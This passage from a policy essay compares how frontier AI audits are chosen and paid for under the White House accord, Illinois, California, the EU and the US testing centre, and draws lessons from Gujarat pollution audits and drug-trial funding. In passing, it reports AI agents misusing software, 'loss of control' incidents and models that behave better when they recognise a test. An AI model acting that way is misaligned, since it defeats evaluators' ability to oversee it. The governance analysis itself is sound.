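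If the auditor finds a fault, the board committee is supposed to make sure someone fixes it, but nobody outside the company can require a fix. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. If someone discovered that a company had falsely claimed to have kept its promises, the company might face a lawsuit for misleading customers or investors.

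The text starts from the principle that every company is responsible for its own technology, which is close to Mark Zuckerberg's earlier position against industry-wide coordination. It also commits the companies to meet regularly and set standards together, and Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. He may have changed his mind, or he may expect the companies to decide little at the meetings.

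### A compulsory audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law applies to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

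The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version from before the governor signed it, sets out the terms in more detail. The developer selects the auditor and may pay it, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. An evaluator that invests in AI shares, as Epoch does, would therefore probably have to sell any shares it held in a developer before auditing that developer.

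The auditor has a legal right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. These limits resemble OpenAI's terms for its outside evaluators, but an OpenAI evaluator that can't get a document has only a contract or publicity to rely on.

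The Illinois audit covers whether the company wrote, published and followed a safety framework. Mowshowitz complained that none of OpenAI's four outside assessments would check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. An Illinois audit should check this. It will not establish whether the commitments were strong enough, so a developer with a weak framework could pass more easily than one that broke a strict framework once.

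Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each type of redaction. The bill doesn't give the auditor the right to tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right that Apollo and Transluce negotiated with OpenAI. State officials have a clear right only to the redacted report, although the attorney general could seek the full one in a lawsuit.

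Failing to follow the framework is an offence, so although a bad audit result is not one itself, the report could give the attorney general a reason to sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour, so it may worry more about the published report than the fine.

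The developer can also hire a different auditor the next year. The ban on payment for results does not prevent this, because a developer can pay a critical auditor in full and then not renew the contract. Illinois will charge large developers a share of what it costs to administer the law, and it could have used the same fee to fund audits. If ten developers each needed a $3 million audit, the state could collect the $30 million through the fee and have officials assign the auditors. The developers would pay the same amount but could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another year's work.

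New York may also require an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that the RAISE Act requires one independent audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it. Levi and colleagues, however, describe Illinois as the only one of the states with an audit requirement.

### Rules for auditors in California

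California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The laws regulate anyone who sells audits of AI companies, but neither requires a company to have one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

From January 2029, anyone who carries out a covered AI audit, meaning one that checks the systems a company needs to comply with state law, must first register with the state. An auditor must refuse work if a financial, business or employment interest would be likely to impair its objectivity, and it can't evaluate its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company later would be covered only by the vaguer rule about interests, if at all.

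Auditors can also apply for a higher credential, as an Independent Verification Organization. This tier is voluntary.

A company has a strong reason to buy even an audit it doesn't need, because the audit may reduce its liability if its AI harms someone. Suppose a developer faces a 5% chance of having to pay $200 million, and a good audit would halve the payment. The audit is then worth $5 million to the developer on average. But if only a favourable report brings this benefit, the developer has the same $5 million incentive to find an auditor who will write one. The registration rules make that harder by barring auditors with an obvious conflict of interest from taking the job.

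Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry should not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Her law makes auditors more trustworthy but does not require companies to hire one. Newsom may want to go further. In an order on 18 September, he told officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and raised the idea of placing the credentialed organisations inside frontier developers, which would give California its own version of embedded evaluators.

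### Access by right in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models, including by simulating attacks, but doesn't require an outside evaluator. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories promise to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have looked for an evaluator and failed to find one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

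Under the Code, the developer selects the evaluator and reports the results to the EU's AI Office. Article 92 of the Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are insufficient or the Commission suspects a systemic risk. The developer has to provide access, which can include source code.

The EU arrangement is the only one compared here in which a public authority picks and pays the evaluator and also has a legal right to access the model. The UK institute, METR and the New York centre all lack such a right. But the EU's right applies to models that companies put on the European market, so a developer might resist a request to test one it uses only internally. The Commission also needs enough skilled people to use its power, and it competes with developers to hire them.

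Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access is one of the grounds for a fine. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

### Federal bills

Congress had not passed a comparable law by November 2026. The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal, so no developer has to commission or accept an audit under it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have a separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, the same week as the Obernolte and Trahan draft.

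The Illinois bill lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict. The White House accord could not qualify because it imposes no requirements. Congress could still pass a weaker law that expressly overrides state laws, which would end the audit duty developers already have.

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Official evaluation under the EU AI Act |
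|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | The company | The company | The company, from registered auditors | The European Commission |
| Who pays | Presumably the company | The company | The company | The Commission |
| Who receives the report | A committee of the company's board | The company, then state officials in redacted form | The company that ordered it | The Commission |
| What the public sees | Whatever the company publishes | A summary and a redacted report | Possibly nothing, since a company need not order an audit | Whatever the Commission publishes |
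| What follows a bad finding | The committee should see that someone fixes it | The attorney general can sue for breaches | The auditor's report must include remedies | The Commission can demand changes, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer |
| Status in late 2026 | Voluntary | Law, with audits from 2028 | Law, with registration due by 2029 | In force |

### The American testing centre

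The United States also has a public body that tests models, housed in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. At $300,000 per employee, the budget would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing. METR's donors committed about seven times as much in six months.

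Like the UK institute, the centre depends on developers for access to their models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, but Meta was not among the five. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. The agreements are voluntary, and no law guarantees that the centre will continue to exist.

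#### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became the centre's director. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job. The White House asked him to resign after four days.

The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. A month earlier, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk because it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that some officials thought he was removed because of the dispute.

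Giving up shares removes a financial conflict but not friendships or loyalty to former colleagues, so it was reasonable to ask whether Burns should judge Anthropic's models. The usual remedy is to stand aside from decisions about a former employer, but that would have been awkward for a director who had worked at two of the five companies. The reported worry was about Anthropic and not OpenAI, however, which suggests that the dispute mattered more than any general rule about former employers.

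Ian Hogarth also gave up a stake in Anthropic, and he still chairs the UK institute. The comparison could affect recruitment, because a researcher thinking of leaving a developer for the American centre now has to consider giving up valuable shares for a job that could end within a week.

#### Who controls the centre

In June, administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order on AI. They also had it take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In August, members of Congress began asking why the public reports had stopped. The centre had not resumed them by November.

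Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute became acting director. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration was planning in October to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former officials, but their account fits the October plan.

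Some people think an office close to the president may get more attention and perhaps more money, and that a White House that understands the test results could act on them faster. There are also good reasons to keep some findings, such as instructions for a cyberattack, secret. Critics fear that officials could change or soften findings to please the industry. No evidence has emerged that anyone has done so, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice while the centre publishes nothing.

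Because the American centre is publicly funded, no developer can close it by refusing to pay. But public funding has not given it control over its director, its reports or its chain of command. In August it could not publish anything, while METR could publish facts that embarrassed OpenAI.

Developers may want a strong public tester. OpenAI asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding and urged officials to preserve its power. It may value the centre's expertise, and may also prefer a familiar civilian body to security officials who could delay its models.

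The White House has also kept its testing rules private, which displeased smaller developers, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The rules are a voluntary framework, completed in August, for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that can't read the rules will find it hard to prepare for the tests, and the public can't tell what a model has passed.

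### Do voluntary arrangements delay binding rules?

The events of 2026 offer some evidence that voluntary schemes delay laws, but much of it rests only on timing. Stronger evidence would be a legislator who dropped a bill and cited such a scheme as the reason.

In early May, news outlets reported that the administration was considering a compulsory review of models before release. A day later, Google, Microsoft and xAI announced voluntary agreements with the testing centre. In June, Trump signed an order for a voluntary review, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed, according to Fortune (2026). The companies' offers appear to have prevented a compulsory scheme.

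The companies' agreements may have influenced the administration's choice of a voluntary review. But David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation, and an administration that agreed with him would have chosen a voluntary review anyway. The companies also can't have negotiated their agreements in one day, so the agreements were not a response to the news reports. The companies might have known earlier what officials were considering, but that is a guess.

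The White House's instruction to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves is better evidence, because the government reportedly delayed further action until they did so. But the same administration strongly opposed state AI laws, including the one in Illinois, so it might not have acted anyway.

Illinois and California passed their audit laws when developers were already giving evaluators access and credits. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and sent representatives to the signing. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI also endorsed it. In WTOP News's coverage, the main industry objection to the audits came from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, which argued that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgements.

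The day after the accord, Newsom signed laws restricting how employers use AI and criticised Trump for failing to pass federal rules, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. The timing does not show that the laws were a response to the accord. The legislature had finished its session on 31 August, and the governor had until 30 September to sign bills, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains. He would have had to decide by then whatever Trump did.

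OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, a voluntary policy, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and designed it to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. That match is good evidence that state law shaped the policy, and it is stronger evidence than the publication date.

In all these episodes the companies offered access, promises or political support. None visibly involved money for evaluators, so we can learn little from them about whether funding in particular delays laws. The argument that laws were delayed is plausible at the federal level but weak in the states.

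### Do they build the capacity that laws need?

The evidence that voluntary work builds capacity is more direct. The Illinois bill requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo got much of that experience through voluntary work with developers. If a law had required audits in 2023, very few people would have been qualified to do them.

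If ten developers each need an annual audit, and each audit takes six people four months, like Apollo's work at OpenAI, the audits would require 20 people working full-time. That seems manageable, but demand could grow quickly. Analysts expect about 30 models to exceed the 10²⁶ threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Illinois requires audits of developers, not individual models, but more models probably means more developers and longer audits.

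Some of the people who gained the right experience on voluntary projects may be unavailable for required audits. METR refuses fees from AI companies, so it would have to turn down paid audits or use charitable donations to cover a rich company's legal duty. Goodfire is helping OpenAI monitor and debug its training, which could disqualify it as an auditor because California's rules forbid auditors from evaluating their own earlier work.

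Audit standards are scarcer than staff. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist for frontier models. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to meet and write some. Auditors in Illinois could then judge developers by standards the developers wrote, with no change to the law. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before 2028. If developers published the results, state officials and independent researchers could still help decide what a good audit looks like.

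Voluntary arrangements can both help a law work and weaken it. Illinois could keep more of the benefit by adopting standards from a public body, but the obvious candidate, the American testing centre, isn't publishing.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, ITPro reported. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

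According to ITPro, OpenAI announced its agreements with the four outside evaluators after California had sued, so the suit is not evidence that those agreements failed to protect the company. But OpenAI had already given METR credits for the Hugging Face investigation in the summer, and the attorney general still sued.

Altman had promised embedded evaluators two months earlier, so the suit did not cause the agreements, though it might have affected the day they were announced. ITPro wrote that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but OpenAI had only linked the agreements to the White House accord.

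In a lawsuit, California can get evidence that a voluntary evaluator cannot. With a court's backing, it can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, including people not on OpenAI's approved list.

Evaluators' published work can also help the state. METR's report describes how OpenAI restarted its tests in July after agents had misused its software. Anyone preparing a case can use that account, even though OpenAI supplied the credits for the report. A developer may respond by redacting more next time, which is one reason to put the right to publish in a law instead of a contract.

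Once California's SB 813 and AB 1405 take full effect, a developer accused of causing harm may be able to cite a favourable audit to argue for reduced liability. The court would then have to decide how much weight to give a report from an auditor the developer chose and paid.

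## What other industries show about paying one's own inspector

Under the Illinois law, AI developers will choose and pay their own auditors, as companies in many other industries already do. Economists and medical researchers have measured how such arrangements affect findings. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the pollution regulator let researchers change how half the factories in a study got their auditors.

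### Why Gujarat's auditors found so little pollution

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory in a later study of the audits had to hire and pay a private audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit the factory three times a year, measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report the results to the factory and the regulator.

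The court tried to limit the conflict of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed that these rules did not produce honest reports. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480, for an audit. Proper sampling and analysis would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors could expect to gain business if they were known to be lenient and to lose a client if they reported high pollution. The regulator did not trust the reports, so it gave them only a cursory review.

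### What the researchers changed

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers assigned about half of them at random to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one.

Factories in the new system could not choose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random from the certified firms that had volunteered. They paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the measurements and usually left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit and without warning the factory.

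In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, which they judged by comparing the auditors' readings with the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000, so rewarding accuracy did not raise the total cost.

### How the reports and the pollution changed

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made unannounced visits to factories in both groups. Under the old system, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93% of readings for particulates, the soot and dust that come out of chimneys, were within the limit, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

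The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the factories in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms.

Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap.

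The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions. These factories were the most likely to face severe penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

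### Which safeguard did the work?

The researchers tested the measures together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at factories in the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the other factories, just as the accuracy payments began. But they did not randomise the timing, so another change that year could have caused the rise.

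Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depended on one another. If factories had still chosen their auditors, lenient auditors would have attracted clients even if someone else paid them. Without repeat checks, an assigned auditor could have kept the higher fee, skipped the measurements and taken a bribe. This is a good reason to adopt the measures together, although the experiment didn't test them separately.

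A blogger, gulzar05 (2015), objected that nobody needed a long and expensive experiment to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors chosen and paid by the factory, and called the old system a straw man. Gujarat was an extreme case, since an audit there often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include. An 80% improvement would be impossible in an industry where most reports are already honest. But in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. The blogger noted that some Indian states do randomly assign auditors to small public works such as school buildings.

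Inspecting more often seems to have been less effective. In a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the researchers reported that extra inspections by the regulator improved compliance only modestly and at a high cost. They tentatively estimated that the new audit system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits.

Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state in 2015. Software now chooses the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official can influence the choice. The factory pays a fixed fee. J-PAL does not report how accurate audits have been since 2015. That information matters because the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the people doing repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

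India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, also require auditors to be assigned at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and authority could still damage the auditors' credibility.

### Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Medicine offers much more evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 40 of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 51 of 100 sponsored studies would.

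| Outcome | How much more likely in sponsored studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product found effective | 1.27 times | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 times | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favourable findings on harms | 1.37 times | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |

The result on harms is too uncertain to show whether sponsorship makes a difference. Unfortunately, harm is the outcome most like the dangers that AI evaluators look for.

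The review found an association between industry sponsorship and favorable results. Lisa Bero, its senior author, said that it provided "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), but that is too strong. A company may pay for a large trial only after smaller ones suggest that its drug works, while a public funder may choose drugs whose value is in doubt. Sponsored trials would then have better results even if everyone ran them honestly.

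Cochrane also found that sponsored studies were less likely than other studies to reach conclusions that matched their own results. Sponsors' choice of promising drugs can't easily explain this difference, but only six papers examined it.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, came closer to isolating the effect of funding by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. For example, ScienceBlog reported that the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much about Effexor, but Oostrom found the same pattern across many drugs.

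Publication bias, the tendency to publish favourable results and withhold others, was an important part of the explanation. Suppose a company runs ten honest trials comparing its drug with an equally good rival, and its drug comes out ahead in five. If the company publishes those five and only one of the others, readers see its drug win five times out of six, even though every published trial is sound. This may be why Cochrane found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on standard quality checks, and better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment).

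An AI developer could mislead the public in the same way by commissioning three honest evaluations and publishing only the best one. Oostrom found that registering trials before they start may reduce the problem in medicine. AI developers could publicly list each evaluation before it begins, so readers would notice if a report never appeared.

A study's results may depend on the researchers' own finances as well as on who funded it. According to Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials*, a study in The BMJ found that more than half of the lead researchers on drug trials had financial ties to the industry. Trials led by researchers with these ties were more likely to report positive results, even after accounting for industry funding. An evaluator that accepts no fees should therefore still ask whether its staff own shares in the companies they test.

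### A research institute with two opposed funders

The Health Effects Institute in Boston has taken money from the car industry since 1980 to study whether cars make people ill. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, the institute's president, Greenbaum (2022), traced its origins to a 1977 law that required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and each produced science to defend its own position. The head of the EPA and the industry's chief executives agreed to set up a body whose findings both sides could trust.

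The EPA provides half of the institute's core funding, and 28 makers or sellers of vehicles and engines provide the other half, according to an undated page in the EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*. The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors agree on the institute's board. The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors to approve the members. One committee chooses studies through open competition, and the other reviews the results.

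Sponsors can comment on the institute's five-year research plan, but they take no part in choosing, supervising or reviewing studies. The institute publishes every result with a commentary from the review committee. Its researchers may also publish in scientific journals, but they must report every analysis to the institute in full. These publication and reporting rules make it hard for anyone to hide an unwelcome result.

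The institute takes no position on policy. Its board worries that if it called for stricter limits on exhaust fumes, people would suspect that its next study was designed to justify those limits.

One of its best-known projects was a reanalysis of two large American studies that had linked air pollution to early death. Industry groups disputed the studies, which supported stricter rules. The EPA, Congress and industry all asked for the reanalysis, and the institute's team got access to all the data. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings, although half of the institute's funders were vehicle makers, who would have hoped for a different result.

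This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody has compared the institute with an otherwise similar one that lacked its rules, and Greenbaum was describing his own organisation. The rules may work partly because the two funders, the car makers and the EPA, want different things, so each would have a reason to object if the other tried to suppress a study. A fund paid for only by AI developers would lack this protection. The institute's sponsors also renew their funding every five years, so both could still cut it after a run of unwelcome results.

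### Industry fees at the US drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell their drugs, and those companies pay most of the cost of the reviews. Before 1992, taxpayers paid for all of it, according to the FDA's *PDUFA Fact Sheet*. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which introduced these fees. In the 2025 financial year, fees covered $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion the FDA spent on drug reviews, or 77%, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, nonetheless describes such fees as a supplement to public money.

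The law makes it hard for a company to use its fee to influence a particular decision. The company must pay when it applies, before the FDA decides on the drug. The FDA pools the fees, so reviewers don't depend on the company whose drug they are assessing. A company that dislikes a decision can't switch to a more lenient agency without giving up the American market, much as a brokerage can't easily leave FINRA.

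About 80% of the FDA's planned fee income comes from yearly charges on drugs already approved. The law sets a target for total fee income and then divides it among the companies, so approving another drug mostly lowers the charge on each of the others rather than raising the FDA's income.

Congress also protected the public share of the budget. The FDA can't collect and spend the fees unless it spends a minimum amount of public money on drug reviews. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million and the FDA spent $399 million. Without such a rule, a government could use industry fees as an excuse to stop paying.

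The industry has more influence over how the whole agency works. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and the companies negotiate a letter on how the agency will use the money. These talks are largely private, according to Citeline's *Bending PDUFA's Cost Curve*. If Congress does not renew the current law by 30 September 2027, the FDA will lose its power to collect the fees, as the industry group BIO (2026) points out. The agency would therefore find it hard to walk away from the talks.

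POGO, a watchdog group, reported that in an earlier round the FDA had promised to make more use of "real-world evidence", meaning data from outside controlled trials, which was what the industry wanted. The promise does not prove that the FDA approved a bad drug, and such evidence can be useful. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA who helped introduce the fees, told POGO that the fees had made the agency stronger on balance but that "subtle biases" could creep in.

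The agreements, which pair fees with performance goals, also got the companies faster reviews, according to American Action Forum's *Primer*. Patients benefit from faster reviews when the drugs are good. But an AI evaluator whose budget depended on meeting deadlines might hesitate to ask for another month when it found something strange.

### A pooled fund for AI assessments

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund to pay for outside tests of general-purpose AI. Each leading developer would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, which Koivula and Tlaie estimated at $10 million to $50 million a year for a top company. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

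They also proposed requiring evaluators to be accredited and to rotate between developers after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

The fund could probably pay for the audits, since the ten in the Illinois example would cost $30 million in total, less than the largest single contribution. It is harder to know whether the fund would make the audits more honest, but its safeguards can be compared with those in Gujarat.

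| Safeguard | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's new system | Proposed AI fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on years with one client | Three years | Three years | Yes, but no period set |
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | A random draw | The fund |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | A central pool |
| Repeat checks | None | 20% of readings | None specified |
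| Pay for accuracy | No | In the second year | No |

Auditors in Gujarat falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit despite accreditation and rotation. Any benefit from the AI fund would therefore have to come mostly from preventing developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. The biggest omission is the repeat check. Koivula and Tlaie do endorse the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person must approve important work, but this is a weaker safeguard if both people work for the same evaluator.

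The Gujarat experiment is also imperfect evidence for a company-financed fund. Its central pool held money the researchers had raised for the study, so the factories had no contributions to withhold. AI developers could threaten to leave a voluntary fund if it kept choosing strict evaluators. Drawing evaluators at random from a qualified list would give developers less reason to pressure the people who run the fund, though they could still dispute who belonged on the list.

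Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund by expanding its AI Safety Fund. They cite the Meridian Institute, which managed the AI Safety Fund, as a precedent for an independent administrator, but the Forum now runs that fund itself. A new fund would need a rule that names an independent successor to its administrator in advance. It could also follow the Health Effects Institute by getting half its money from a government and letting its board appoint reviewers without the funders' approval.

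A law could make the contributions compulsory, as one does for drug companies. But if they were based on capital spending, a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company could pay much less than a rival that builds its own data centres. Charging each developer according to the computing power it uses to train and run its models would treat the two more equally.

### Where AI differs from factories and drugs

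Random assignment works best when there are many auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms audited factories in the experiment's first year. If only four evaluators were qualified to test frontier models, each would have a one in four chance of getting the same developer again the next year. Knowing they would soon be back, evaluators might want to stay on good terms with developers. Conflicts of interest would further reduce the number of available evaluators, and METR would have to decide whether its refusal of AI companies' money applied to money from a pool.

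Changing evaluators every year could also waste much of their work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex industries, where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about each client. METR needed three visits to OpenAI before it had most of the relevant records of the Hugging Face attack. A two- or three-year assignment would let an evaluator use what it had learned, as long as the developer couldn't end the assignment early or choose whether to extend it.

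Having few evaluators might make them more honest, since a large, well-known evaluator has more to lose if people catch it being dishonest. Duflo and colleagues considered this but noted that in the United States reputation had not been enough to keep reports reliable, even in markets with very few firms.

Secrecy makes AI models harder to recheck than factories. An engineering college could visit a factory without warning and measure the same chimney with the same equipment. A second AI evaluator would need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and by then the developer might have changed it. Evaluators also lack an agreed way to measure many of the dangers, so two honest teams could get different answers. Epoch and OpenAI reported very different scores for o3 on FrontierMath, even though marking a maths answer is much easier than deciding whether a model meant to deceive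 someone.

A fund could still check part of the work. Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 transcripts and the fund gives a random 200 of them to a second team working on the developer's premises. If the evaluator marked 10 of the 200 as deceptive and the second team marked 40, the fund would know to investigate. Developers would have to keep the transcripts and a copy of the model as it was during the test. But paying evaluators to agree with the second team would be risky, because they might guess what it would say instead of using their own judgement.

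Advance warning is a problem in both industries. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits beforehand under both systems, so a factory could run its cleaning equipment on the day of the visit. AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it, even if the developer has done nothing to prepare them. Records of ordinary use would help evaluators detect this, but developers hold those records too.

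AI developers can also release several models a year, which is too fast for some of these arrangements. In 1986, six years after its launch, the Health Effects Institute had 49 research projects under way and had finished only four, according to *Air Quality Standards* by the GAO, the US government's audit office. Similar committees could choose research on better testing methods, but they would be too slow to organise a test before each release. For that, a fund would need to assign evaluators to developers in advance, so that testing could start as soon as a model was ready. The developer could still release the model before the evaluators finished, whereas a drug company has to wait for the FDA's approval.
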